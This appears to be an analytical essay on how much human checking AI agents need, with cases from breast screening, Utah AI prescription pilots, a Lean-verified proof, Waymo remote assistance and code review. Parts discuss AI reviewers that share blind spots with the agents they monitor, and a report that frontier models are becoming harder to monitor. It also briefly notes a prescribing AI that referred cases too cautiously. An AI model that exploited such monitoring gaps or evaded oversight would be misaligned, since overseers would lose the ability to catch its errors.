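Companies that sell measurement tools to software teams have reported that code now waits longer for review. Faros AI, one such company, published figures in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%.

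If the 91% increase were in reviewers' active work on each pull request, they would be spending nearly four times as many hours on review in total. That is hard to believe, so most of the increase is probably waiting time. As with the waiting agents at Anthropic, the delay doesn't measure people's working hours. If 12 changes arrive each day and the reviewers can handle ten, the queue grows by two changes a day while the reviewers' hours stay the same.

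Higher output figures don't show whether oversight takes less work either. *Big Tech Engineering Performance Rose 150% Per Developer Over 18 Months*, a press release from Navigara, another seller of such tools, scored 137,592 changes to public code from six organisations, including Google and Microsoft. If the company's scoring is sound, a rise of that size would mean each developer had 60% less time for each unit of output. But the score doesn't separate writing code from reviewing it.

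### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have tracked hours of oversight per unit of work across several generations of models. METR's pilot compares two models on one task, but counts oversight together with other work. Its transcript study comes closer to measuring this ratio, but covers only one month. Anthropic's session data span seven months and several models, but include no estimate of how long people spent reading and deciding.

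METR could fill part of this gap by repeating its transcript study each time its staff change models, and adding the time that colleagues spend on review. It would also have to compare similar tasks. Suppose oversight takes 0.2 hours per hour of work on routine changes and 0.5 on difficult ones, and a new model halves both. If the staff respond by switching agents from only routine changes to only difficult ones, measured oversight will rise from 0.2 to 0.25 hours per hour of work, although both kinds of change have become easier to oversee.

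METR may already have some of the data. Its survey of technical workers also asked how they review agents' work and what agents may do without permission, but METR has not yet analysed the answers. Asking the same people again after they change models would show whether they had loosened their rules, but not how many hours that had saved them.

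## Where has human checking been cut, and what made that possible?

Even without such measurements, we can point to cases in medicine, mathematics, software and transport where people have clearly stopped making certain checks. Not all of these cases involve agents. A simple rule for when a check is worth making helps explain why the checks stopped.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when

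p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the work contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the loss that catching it avoids, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose the online shop's agent writes a product description, with a 2% chance of a mistake such as a wrong size. An employee who spends three minutes reading it would have a 90% chance of catching a mistake. At $60 an hour, the check costs $3. If a mistake gets through, a customer complains and someone corrects the page, which costs $20 in all. The check avoids an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $20, or 36 cents, which is less than the $3 it costs, so the shop should skip it.

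Now suppose the agent converts the shop's customer database, with a 0.5% chance of destroying the data, a loss of $200,000. An engineer could catch 80% of such errors with a two-hour trial run on a copy, which costs $120. The check avoids an average loss of $800, so it is worthwhile even though the agent is a quarter as likely to fail as in the first example. It would remain worthwhile until the agent's failure rate fell below 0.075%.

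If the shop had a reliable backup and could restore the data for $5,000, the trial run would avoid an average loss of only $20. The shop could then skip the trial run, even though the agent is no better than before.

Longer horizons affect both *p* and *L*. In the half-life model, doubling the horizon roughly halves a small risk of failure on the same task. But if the company responds by handing over tasks twice as long, the risk per task goes back up, and each failure may cause a larger loss. The table assumes that a check catches 90% of errors and that the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task.

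| Situation | Chance of an error | Loss if it gets through | Average loss a check avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour task | 5% | $1,000 | $45 |
| Same task, horizon twice as long | 2.5% | $1,000 | $22.50 |
| Four-hour task, horizon twice as long | 5% | $2,000 | $90 |

A $30 check is worth its cost in the first row but not in the second. It is worth its cost again in the third row, even if the longer task makes it almost three times as expensive. Losses can also grow faster than task length, for example if a company that trusted its agents with drafts starts to trust them with payments.

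### One radiologist instead of two

The best evidence that people can safely check less comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them spot cancers.

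In breast screening, interim results in 2023 showed 44% less reading work for radiologists who used AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. At that rate, 100 scans need about 110 readings instead of 200, which accounts for the saving. The AI replaced most of the second readings, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

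*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in the interim results, 2.2% of women were called back for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it. For every 1,000 women screened, the programme saved nearly 900 readings and called back about two more women. Radiologists would have saved less work if the AI had sent many more healthy women for further tests.

Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, according to a later analysis summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, since some would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years after a clear screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule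 out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it did.

Other programmes may save less reading work. In Denmark, it fell by 33.5% after AI was introduced, and *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cautions that the benefits depend on the tool and on how a programme uses it.

### Plans to check prescriptions by sampling

Utah plans to go further with prescriptions and let most of them go out with no doctor looking at them at all. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of an app that prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

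- For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription.
- For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app has escalated.

The plan for Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions would reduce routine reviews from two per prescription to one, and then to about one for every ten prescriptions. ABC News reports that physicians will review the sample monthly, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says weekly. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state.

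A sample catches few individual errors. If ten in 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a 10% sample will contain about one of them. Physicians sample mainly to check whether the AI still works as well as it did when they reviewed every prescription. Suppose they review 100 prescriptions a month and investigate if they find four or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, they will raise a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months, but if it climbs to 5%, they will detect the increase in about 74% of months.

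Very rare errors are unlikely to appear in a sample, however, and even a clean record on every case proves little about them. If none of 500 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of cases). The better argument for sampling in this pilot is that the possible harm is limited, because the app can only choose from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

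An older pilot in Utah shows that such plans can take a long time to reduce anyone's work. An AI made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In that phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request.

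In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections were arguably false alarms. These figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

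The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in nearly a third of them. This caution limits how much physicians' work can be reduced. If physicians reviewed only a tenth of the renewals the AI recommended, they would still handle about seven of those for every 100 requests, plus the 28 the AI passed on. Their work would fall by about two-thirds if every case took the same time, but it could fall less because the AI probably passes on the harder cases.

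### A proof and a program too long to read

Some work is too long for people to read in full. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It is 17 million lines long, so reading it at ten seconds per line would take more than 20 working years.

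Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). None of these people needed evidence that Claude is usually right, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. In the decision rule, *d* is close to 1 and the human part of *c* is tiny compared with the length of the work.

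Software has no equally complete check, but rewriting an existing program comes closest to having one. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, from July 2026, describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. At ten seconds a line, reading each day's share of nearly 49,000 lines would take about 135 hours, so the engineer can't have supervised the work by reading all of it.

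As with the rewritten research software, the old version can supply the right answer for any test. But users may rely on behaviour that nobody has written a test for. The 11 days don't include any time people later spend on faults in that untested behaviour.

### How many driverless cars does one person assist?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about 43 cars each. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. They give advice when a car requests help with an unclear situation, and the car can reject it.

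Waymo's figures also give a rough estimate of how much human oversight its cars need. Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week. The fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used less than two minutes of an assistant's shift. If the cars average 20 miles an hour (an assumption, since Waymo doesn't give their speed), each hour of driving takes about 0.06 hours of remote assistance, compared with a full hour of a driver's time without the AI.

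This leaves out other staff, such as the people who clean and repair the cars. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports research suggesting that driverless taxis spread human work across different jobs instead of eliminating it. It is also hard to tell whether the cars need less help than they used to. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

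The arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help, because nobody is watching for mistakes it fails to detect. The advice can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo had said its cars can reject such advice, but this car followed it.

One person can serve 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. Huxiu's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026) reports that many Waymo cars stalled during a power cut in San Francisco and blocked traffic. If a tenth of a 3,000-car fleet needed help at once, more than four cars would be waiting for every assistant on duty. A company that runs many copies of one agent faces a similar risk, because a single change to a shared system could stop them all.

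Waymo's safety record suggests that its cars can operate without constant supervision. Huxiu cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, that covered about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

### What the cases have in common

Each of these cuts depended on at least one favourable term in the decision rule. Lean and the old version of Bun made the work easy to check thoroughly. With acne treatments, the possible loss is limited. The Swedish trial and Waymo's millions of miles of driving showed how often the AI was wrong, which gave people a good estimate of *p*.

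That record is useful only while the work stays the same. Breast scans this year look much like last year's, but a software agent may fix invoices one week and negotiate with a supplier the next. Its success with the invoices is weak evidence that it will negotiate well. Even in a stable task, someone has to keep measuring errors, because a new model or a different group of patients can change the error rate.

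People can cut checking without meeting every one of these conditions. A missed cancer can be fatal, so losses in breast screening are not limited, but the trial measured the effect of removing the second reader. The Riemann proof was a single piece of work with no track record, but the check covered every step. Long, open-ended tasks, such as planning a research programme, usually meet none of the conditions, so a longer horizon alone gives a manager little reason to check them less.

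### How far can AI reviewers replace people?

AI review can make it worthwhile to check work that nobody checked before. Suppose a second model could read the shop's product descriptions for five cents each and catch 80% of the mistakes. It would avoid an average loss of 32 cents per description, so the shop should use it, even though paying a person to do the same job would waste money. Some AI review will therefore add checks that nobody would have done otherwise, and won't save any human time.

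AI can also replace human reviewers in some kinds of work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises another Swedish study of breast screening, in which one radiologist working with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found about 2% fewer, which was close enough to count as no worse by the study's standard. In Anthropic's trial of permission requests, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. In both cases the reviewer had a narrow question to answer.

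AI reviewers are less useful when they make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks. Twenty of those errors come from misunderstanding the instructions in a way that any copy of the same model would repeat. A reviewer using that model misses all 20 but catches 90% of the other 80, so it catches 72 errors and misses 28.

Adding two more copies of the reviewer that catches 72% of errors would still leave 20 errors out of 100, because the copies share the same misunderstanding. A manager who knows only the 72% figure might expect each extra reviewer to catch 72% of what is left, leaving about two. Past a certain point, adding more copies costs money and catches almost no more errors.

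Using a different company's model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Those models are now old, and choosing a wrong answer on a test differs from missing a fault in someone else's work, but the result is a good reason not to assume that reviewers are independent.

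A team can estimate how much its AI reviewers miss by having people check a random sample of the work they passed. If the reviewers pass 900 tasks and engineers find two errors in a sample of 90, about 20 errors have probably got through in total, though an estimate based on two errors is rough. Sampling cuts the engineers' checking from 900 tasks to 90, but the team needs to keep sampling to have evidence that the reviewers work.

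They would also need to repeat the measurement for each new model. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A reviewer that catches nearly every fault in today's agents may therefore miss more in their successors.

### Why people may keep checking when it no longer pays

The law may require a person to make a check even when the check isn't worth making. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah had to waive its own requirements before the Doctronic pilot could begin, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot also raises questions under federal law,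 which a state can't waive.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule, Article 14, which requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the digital omnibus delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

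Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk. It doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, so checking a sample might be enough in some cases. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most software work isn't high-risk under the Act, so the article will have little direct effect on coding agents.

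Professional liability affects much more work, because it changes who bears the loss. Suppose checking the citations in an AI-written court filing takes $200 worth of a lawyer's time. There is a 0.1% chance of a false citation, which would cost the client $20,000 and which the check would almost certainly catch. The check is worth only about $20 to the client. But if a false citation would also cost the lawyer $300,000 in fines and lost business, the lawyer should check. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

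If nobody is clearly liable, a company may check too little, because patients or customers bear part of the loss. TechTarget reports that the health law scholar Michelle Mello criticised Doctronic's contract with Utah for being unclear about who is liable for injuries. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is firmer with Nolla, prohibiting the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Nolla therefore has a financial reason to keep checking as long as its errors are costly.

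Professional bodies can also slow the change. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping this work, but they also know its risks. About three months into the pilot, the state still lacked robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

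Companies' own rules may last just as long. Many software companies require a second person to approve every code change, and auditors often check that this happens. If agents help each engineer make five times as many changes, the same rule requires five times as many approvals. A company could limit the rule to changes that affect payments or customer data. But the manager who proposes this will probably get more blame for the first serious fault than credit for the hours saved, so they have a reason to leave the rule alone.

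## How much supervision will agents need in the coming years?

A company can drop every check that isn't worth making and still spend more hours on oversight if it gives its agents much more work. Whether oversight hours rise depends on how fast task horizons grow, how much longer people take to check longer tasks, and how fast the amount of delegated work grows.

### Combining horizons, checking time and the amount of work

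If an agent works for a stretch *s* between checks, checking takes *c* · *s*^(*a*−1) per hour of work, where *a* sets how fast checking time grows with the length of a piece. In the half-life model, *s* grows in step with the horizon *H*, so checking per hour of work changes as *H*^(*a*−1). Multiplying by *V*, the hours of human work that a company gives its agents, gives

total checking time ∝ V × H^(a−1)

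The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula gives relative changes and not hours.

Kinniment and colleagues estimated that task horizons double every 3.6 months, which would make them about ten times as long after a year. The table shows a hypothetical company that also gives its agents six times as much work after a year.

| *a* | Checking per hour of work after a year | Total checking time if work grows sixfold | Growth in work that would leave the total unchanged |
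|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 times | 0.6 times | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.32 times | 1.9 times | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | unchanged | 6 times | none |

When work grows sixfold, total checking time falls only if *a* is below about 0.22. At that value, a piece of work twice as long takes 17% longer to check. The time needed to compare a program's old and new outputs probably grows this slowly, but the time needed to read contract summaries doesn't.

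The calculation depends on how fast horizons grow, not on their level, which is very uncertain. If every published horizon were twice as long as it should be, the increase would still be tenfold. Changing the doubling time by 10%, which is more than any variant of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed it, would put the yearly increase in *H* between eightfold and 13-fold, and the total for *a* = 0.5 between 1.7 and 2.1 times. The reanalysis could not test whether METR timed more capable people on its harder tasks. If METR did, those tasks would take an average professional longer than METR estimates, and horizons have grown faster than reported.

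### Oversight that the formula leaves out

In the online shop example, an engineer spent 240 minutes supervising a 16-hour change, and only a third of that time went to checking. Suppose the formula applies to the 100 minutes of checking and steering, while the other 140 minutes (specifying, approving, repairing and meta-work) stay the same for each 16 hours of work. Even with *a* = 0, a tenfold longer horizon then cuts the 240 minutes only to 150. If the amount of work also grows sixfold, total oversight rises to 3.75 times its starting level, although checking and steering fall to 0.6 times theirs.

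This is probably too pessimistic. A better agent should leave fewer faults to repair, one set of instructions may cover a longer task, and the same monitors can serve more work. But applying the formula to all oversight assumes that specifying, repairing and meta-work shrink as fast as checking does, which nobody has shown.

The formula also assumes that the company keeps the same standards. Raising the required chance of success per stretch from 95% to 99% makes each stretch about five times shorter. With *a* = 0, checking increases fivefold, so the total in the table rises from 0.6 to 3 times its starting level. With *a* = 1, the total stays the same, because checking an hour of work takes the same time however the work is divided. A shift to harder tasks can also hide an improvement.

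### Checking only the end of a chain

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar trade-off from economic theory. They treat a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can give several consecutive steps to AI as a chain, and a worker then checks only the output of the last step. If that output is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. When checking the last step takes time *t* and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the worker's expected time is

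t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

A longer chain takes no longer to check (*a* = 0), but it fails more often, so the worker has to check more attempts.

In their main example, a worker needs 25 units of time to do the first of three steps, 6 to do the second, and 4 to check the third when AI does it. AI succeeds at the steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Because AI is bad at the second step, a manager might leave the first two to the worker, for an expected total of 35.4 units. Letting AI do all three in a row takes an expected 15.6 units because the worker doesn't have to step in partway through. This holds even though AI completes the whole chain barely a quarter of the time, so the worker checks about four attempts on average.

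The same reasoning applies to the half-life model. A chain of length *s* succeeds with probability 2^(−s/H), so checking takes (t/s) × 2^(s/H) per hour of work. Checking time per hour of work is lowest when *s* is 1.44 × *H*, where the agent succeeds 37% of the time and the worker checks an average of 2.7 attempts. The minimum is 1.9 × t/H, so a tenfold longer horizon still cuts checking per hour of work tenfold, even with repeated checks.

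That result depends on three conditions. Each check must catch every failure, a longer chain must be no harder to check, and a retry must be as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The third condition often fails, because an agent's attempts at the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail. A worker could therefore check attempt after attempt at a task the agent will never get right. On the second condition, Demirer and colleagues note that chaining would still save time if each added step made checking slightly longer, as long as the extra checking took less time than handling the step separately.

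Their theory also implies that savings come in jumps. Suppose a worker takes 8 minutes to do a step by hand and 6 minutes to check one AI attempt. The AI is worth using on that step alone only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. Raising its success rate from 60% to 74% would save no time, but raising it a few points more would. The smooth curve in the formula is therefore at best an average over many kinds of work, and a single team may see no change from one model and a large change from the next.

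### Why companies give agents more work

Falling prices are one reason for *V* to grow. The price of an hour of agents' work includes computing and oversight. If an hour of work needs $5 of computing and 15 minutes from an engineer who costs $60 an hour, it costs $20. A better agent that needs half the oversight would lower the price to $12.50.

How much more work the company then delegates depends on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, use rises by the same factor as the price falls, so the company delegates 1.6 times as much work and its engineers spend 20% less total time on oversight. With an elasticity of 2, it delegates 2.56 times as much work, and they spend 28% more time on oversight. If the cost of computing also halves, the price falls to $10. Total oversight time then stays the same at an elasticity of 1 and doubles at an elasticity of 2.

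Economists call this a rebound. The classic case is coal, which William Stanley Jevons discussed in 1865. More efficient steam engines needed less coal for the same work, but they made steam power worth using in so many more places that Britain burned more coal overall. A rebound that large is plausible for research at an AI company, but much less plausible for preparing payslips at a payroll office.

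Companies also give agents work that nobody did before, which made up 27% of the work people did with Claude in Anthropic's 2025 staff survey. Without these new tasks, staff would have delegated 73 hours of work for every 100 they did delegate, so the tasks raised the volume by 37%, a modest part of a sixfold increase. New tasks may also need proportionally less oversight, because a mistake in an optional dashboard, for example, does little harm and may not justify a check.

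The same survey shows how harder tasks can offset part of an agent's improvement. Over six months, the number of actions Claude chained together without human input rose by 116%. If the tasks had stayed the same, the number of human turns per task might have fallen by slightly more than half. It fell by about a third, from 6.2 to 4.1, while the tasks became more complex.

Recent usage data suggest that *V* is still growing. Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. In a 40-hour week, such a user could at most double those hours, so most further growth in their delegated work has to come from running more agents at once or getting more from each hour. Neither figure measures how many hours of human work agents replaced, so the sixfold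 rise remains an assumption.

### Why the least automated step takes a growing share

When one part of a job gets faster, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. In the shop's most favourable case, checking and steering fall from 100 minutes to ten, while everything else still takes 140 minutes. Specifying then grows from 21% of the engineer's time to 33%, although it still takes 50 minutes.

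Models are also likely to improve fastest on the work that people already find easiest to check. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

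Suppose a company spends half its checking time on work with *a* = 0 and half on work with *a* = 1. If the amount of each kind of work grows sixfold while task horizons grow tenfold, total checking time rises to 3.3 times what it was, and work with *a* = 1 takes up 91% of it. The average *a* across a company's checking time can therefore rise even if no task has become harder to check.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two steps it does fairly well are adjacent, the firm chains them and checks once. If a step it does badly separates them, the firm does best by using no AI at all. The researchers found signs of this in real work. Steps done with AI tended to be adjacent, both in business processes that practitioners had documented in order and in occupations whose tasks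 a language model had put in order. Companies used AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered.

Peter McCrory, an economist who co-wrote the study of Anthropic's staff, also found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task (Fortune, 2026). He says complex work still needs people to direct AI and catch its errors. The finding describes how people used Claude up to July 2026, so it doesn't show which tasks future models will be unable to do.

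The bottleneck argument correctly predicts how people will divide their time, but it doesn't predict their total hours. If a tenth of a job always needs a person, that tenth will eventually take up all the human time, but each person will produce ten times as much. Total human hours will therefore fall unless demand grows at least tenfold. Hochstein gives the same caution using cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety research that began in the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work and adds new tasks, rather than simply reducing it.

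### The limit set by working hours

Human time limits how much supervision agents can get. At Anthropic's August ratio of six agent-hours per employee hour, an employee who did nothing but supervise could spend at most ten minutes on each agent-hour. 华尔街见闻 reports that this ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, so counting them would lower the limit. At the 19-to-one ratio in Anthropic's research teams, the limit is just over three minutes.

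Below the limit, oversight per agent-hour can fall while supervision fills more of the day. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Agent-hours per employee hour | Oversight per agent-hour | Share of the working day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 33% |
| 3 | 12 minutes | 60% |
| 6 | 8 minutes | 80% |
| 12 | 6 minutes | 120% |

From the first row to the third, the attention each agent-hour needs falls by 60%, but the share of the employee's day spent on supervision rises from a third to four-fifths. The employee would probably say, correctly, that supervising agents had become more of a burden, even though a manager reading the agents' logs would see that they needed less help per hour. The workload in the last row would require hiring or overtime.

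The formula gives a rough estimate of when a company might reach this limit. Suppose its staff spend 30% of their time on checking, the number of staff stays the same, and horizons and delegated work grow at the assumed rates. With *a* = 1, checking would take up all their time after about eight months. With *a* = 0.5, this would take nearly two years. With *a* = 0, the share of time spent checking would fall to 18% after one year and keep falling.

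According to Wilmers and colleagues, even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. If that output doubled, reading it would take the whole week.

Past the limit, the company has to change something other than working hours. It can let agents wait, as many of Anthropic's already do. It can hire more supervisors, though experienced ones are scarce. It can also stop delegating work that takes a long time to check, or release some work unchecked.

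If the company insists on checking everything and can't add hours, total checking time is fixed, so the amount of work agents can do grows only as *H*^(1−*a*). In a year when horizons grow tenfold, agents can do ten times as much work with *a* = 0 and 3.2 times as much with *a* = 0.5. With *a* = 1, the amount doesn't grow at all, however capable the agents become. The sixfold rise in work is therefore possible at *a* = 1 only while the company has spare hours or lets checks lapse.

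### Cheap execution and scarce verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this limit. They argue that intelligence is ceasing to limit growth and that the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify what agents have done. They point out that a manager who can judge one agent's work well may still be unable to judge a hundred agents' work at once.

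Their theory compares two costs for each task. The cost to automate it is

c_A = E / (K × (A + P))

where *E* is the task's complexity, *K* is the amount of computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is a company's own data. The cost to verify it is

c_H = w × f / S

Here *w* is the expert's wage, *f* is how long it takes before the truth about the result is known, and *S* is the expert's experience. Doubling the world's computing power halves the first cost and leaves the second unchanged. More experienced experts verify faster but charge more. If twice the experience costs 2.5 times the wage, verifying a task becomes 25% more expensive.

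Agents do a task when the cost of automating it, *c*_A, is lower than the wage, and people can afford to verify it when the cost of checking it, *c*_H, is lower than a budget that reflects the task's value. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, agents can do 60 cheaply, people can afford to verify 45, and 40 meet both conditions. Catalini and colleagues call those 40% the verifiable share and count only that work as productive. Nobody can afford to verify the other 20 tasks that agents can do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use agents for them anyway, because each company gains from the output while others bear much of the risk.

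They measure the danger by the share of tasks that agents can do minus the share that people can afford to verify, which is 15 percentage points here. This understates it, because 20 of the tasks that agents can do go unverified. The gap could even be zero while many tasks went unverified, if people could afford to verify equally many tasks that agents can't do. The share of agents' work that nobody can afford to verify would be a better measure.

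Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen as computing grows. They also expect automation to widen it further, because companies that automate junior work train fewer of the experts they will need as verifiers. Anthropic's shift away from junior technical hires fits this concern. But Catalini and colleagues don't consider this outcome inevitable. They think companies and governments could expand verification too, by investing in monitoring tools and practice for future experts, and by adopting liability rules that make companies pay for their agents' mistakes.

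The theory is only as convincing as its assumptions, one of which is close to a definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check a machine can carry out, such as running a test, as execution, so only what machines can't check still counts as verification that needs people. Verification is then bound to look scarce, because any part that machines take over leaves the category. This makes the theory hard to refute with cases like the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hours people will spend checking depend on how much machines can't check, which the definition doesn't settle.

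The cost formula also counts time spent waiting for feedback as labour. Catalini and colleagues do this deliberately, because an expert who approves an investment is responsible for it until the result is known years later. But the expert may spend only a few days on the decision. And when a task repeats, people may have to wait for the outcome only once. The Swedish breast-screening trial needed two years of follow-up, but a screening programme can apply the trial's result to many later scans.

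Counting all unverified work as worthless is also too strict. The shop was right not to check its product descriptions, because checking them would have cost more than the mistakes it prevented. That assumption makes more sense for work that can do serious damage without anyone noticing.

Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two share blind spots. The risk is real, but a company can measure it with audits, and AI review has already replaced some human review of narrow questions. The theory is therefore most convincing for long, unusual tasks with slow feedback and neither a test nor a track record.

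### If AI can replace the best researchers

This could soon be out of date if AI becomes good enough to do the checking too. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

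The largest reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. Lifland and colleagues infer from this estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4%.

They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

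- Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their forecasting model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

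Others have reached similar conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

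Most of these forecasts draw on the same company's data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR also disclosed that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Lifland and colleagues describe their search for what their model got wrong as highly preliminary. Still, AI progress has repeatedly been faster than forecast, and a manager planning for the next two years shouldn't treat the forecast by Lifland and colleagues as a remote possibility.

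What would such an AI do to oversight labour? Let *h* be the share of checking that people still do themselves. The formula becomes

total human checking time ∝ h × V × H^(a−1)

A low enough *h* offsets any increase in the other factors. With *a* = 1 and six times as much work, human checking time falls if AI does more than five-sixths of the checking. With a hundred times as much work, AI has to do more than 99% of the checking for human time to fall.

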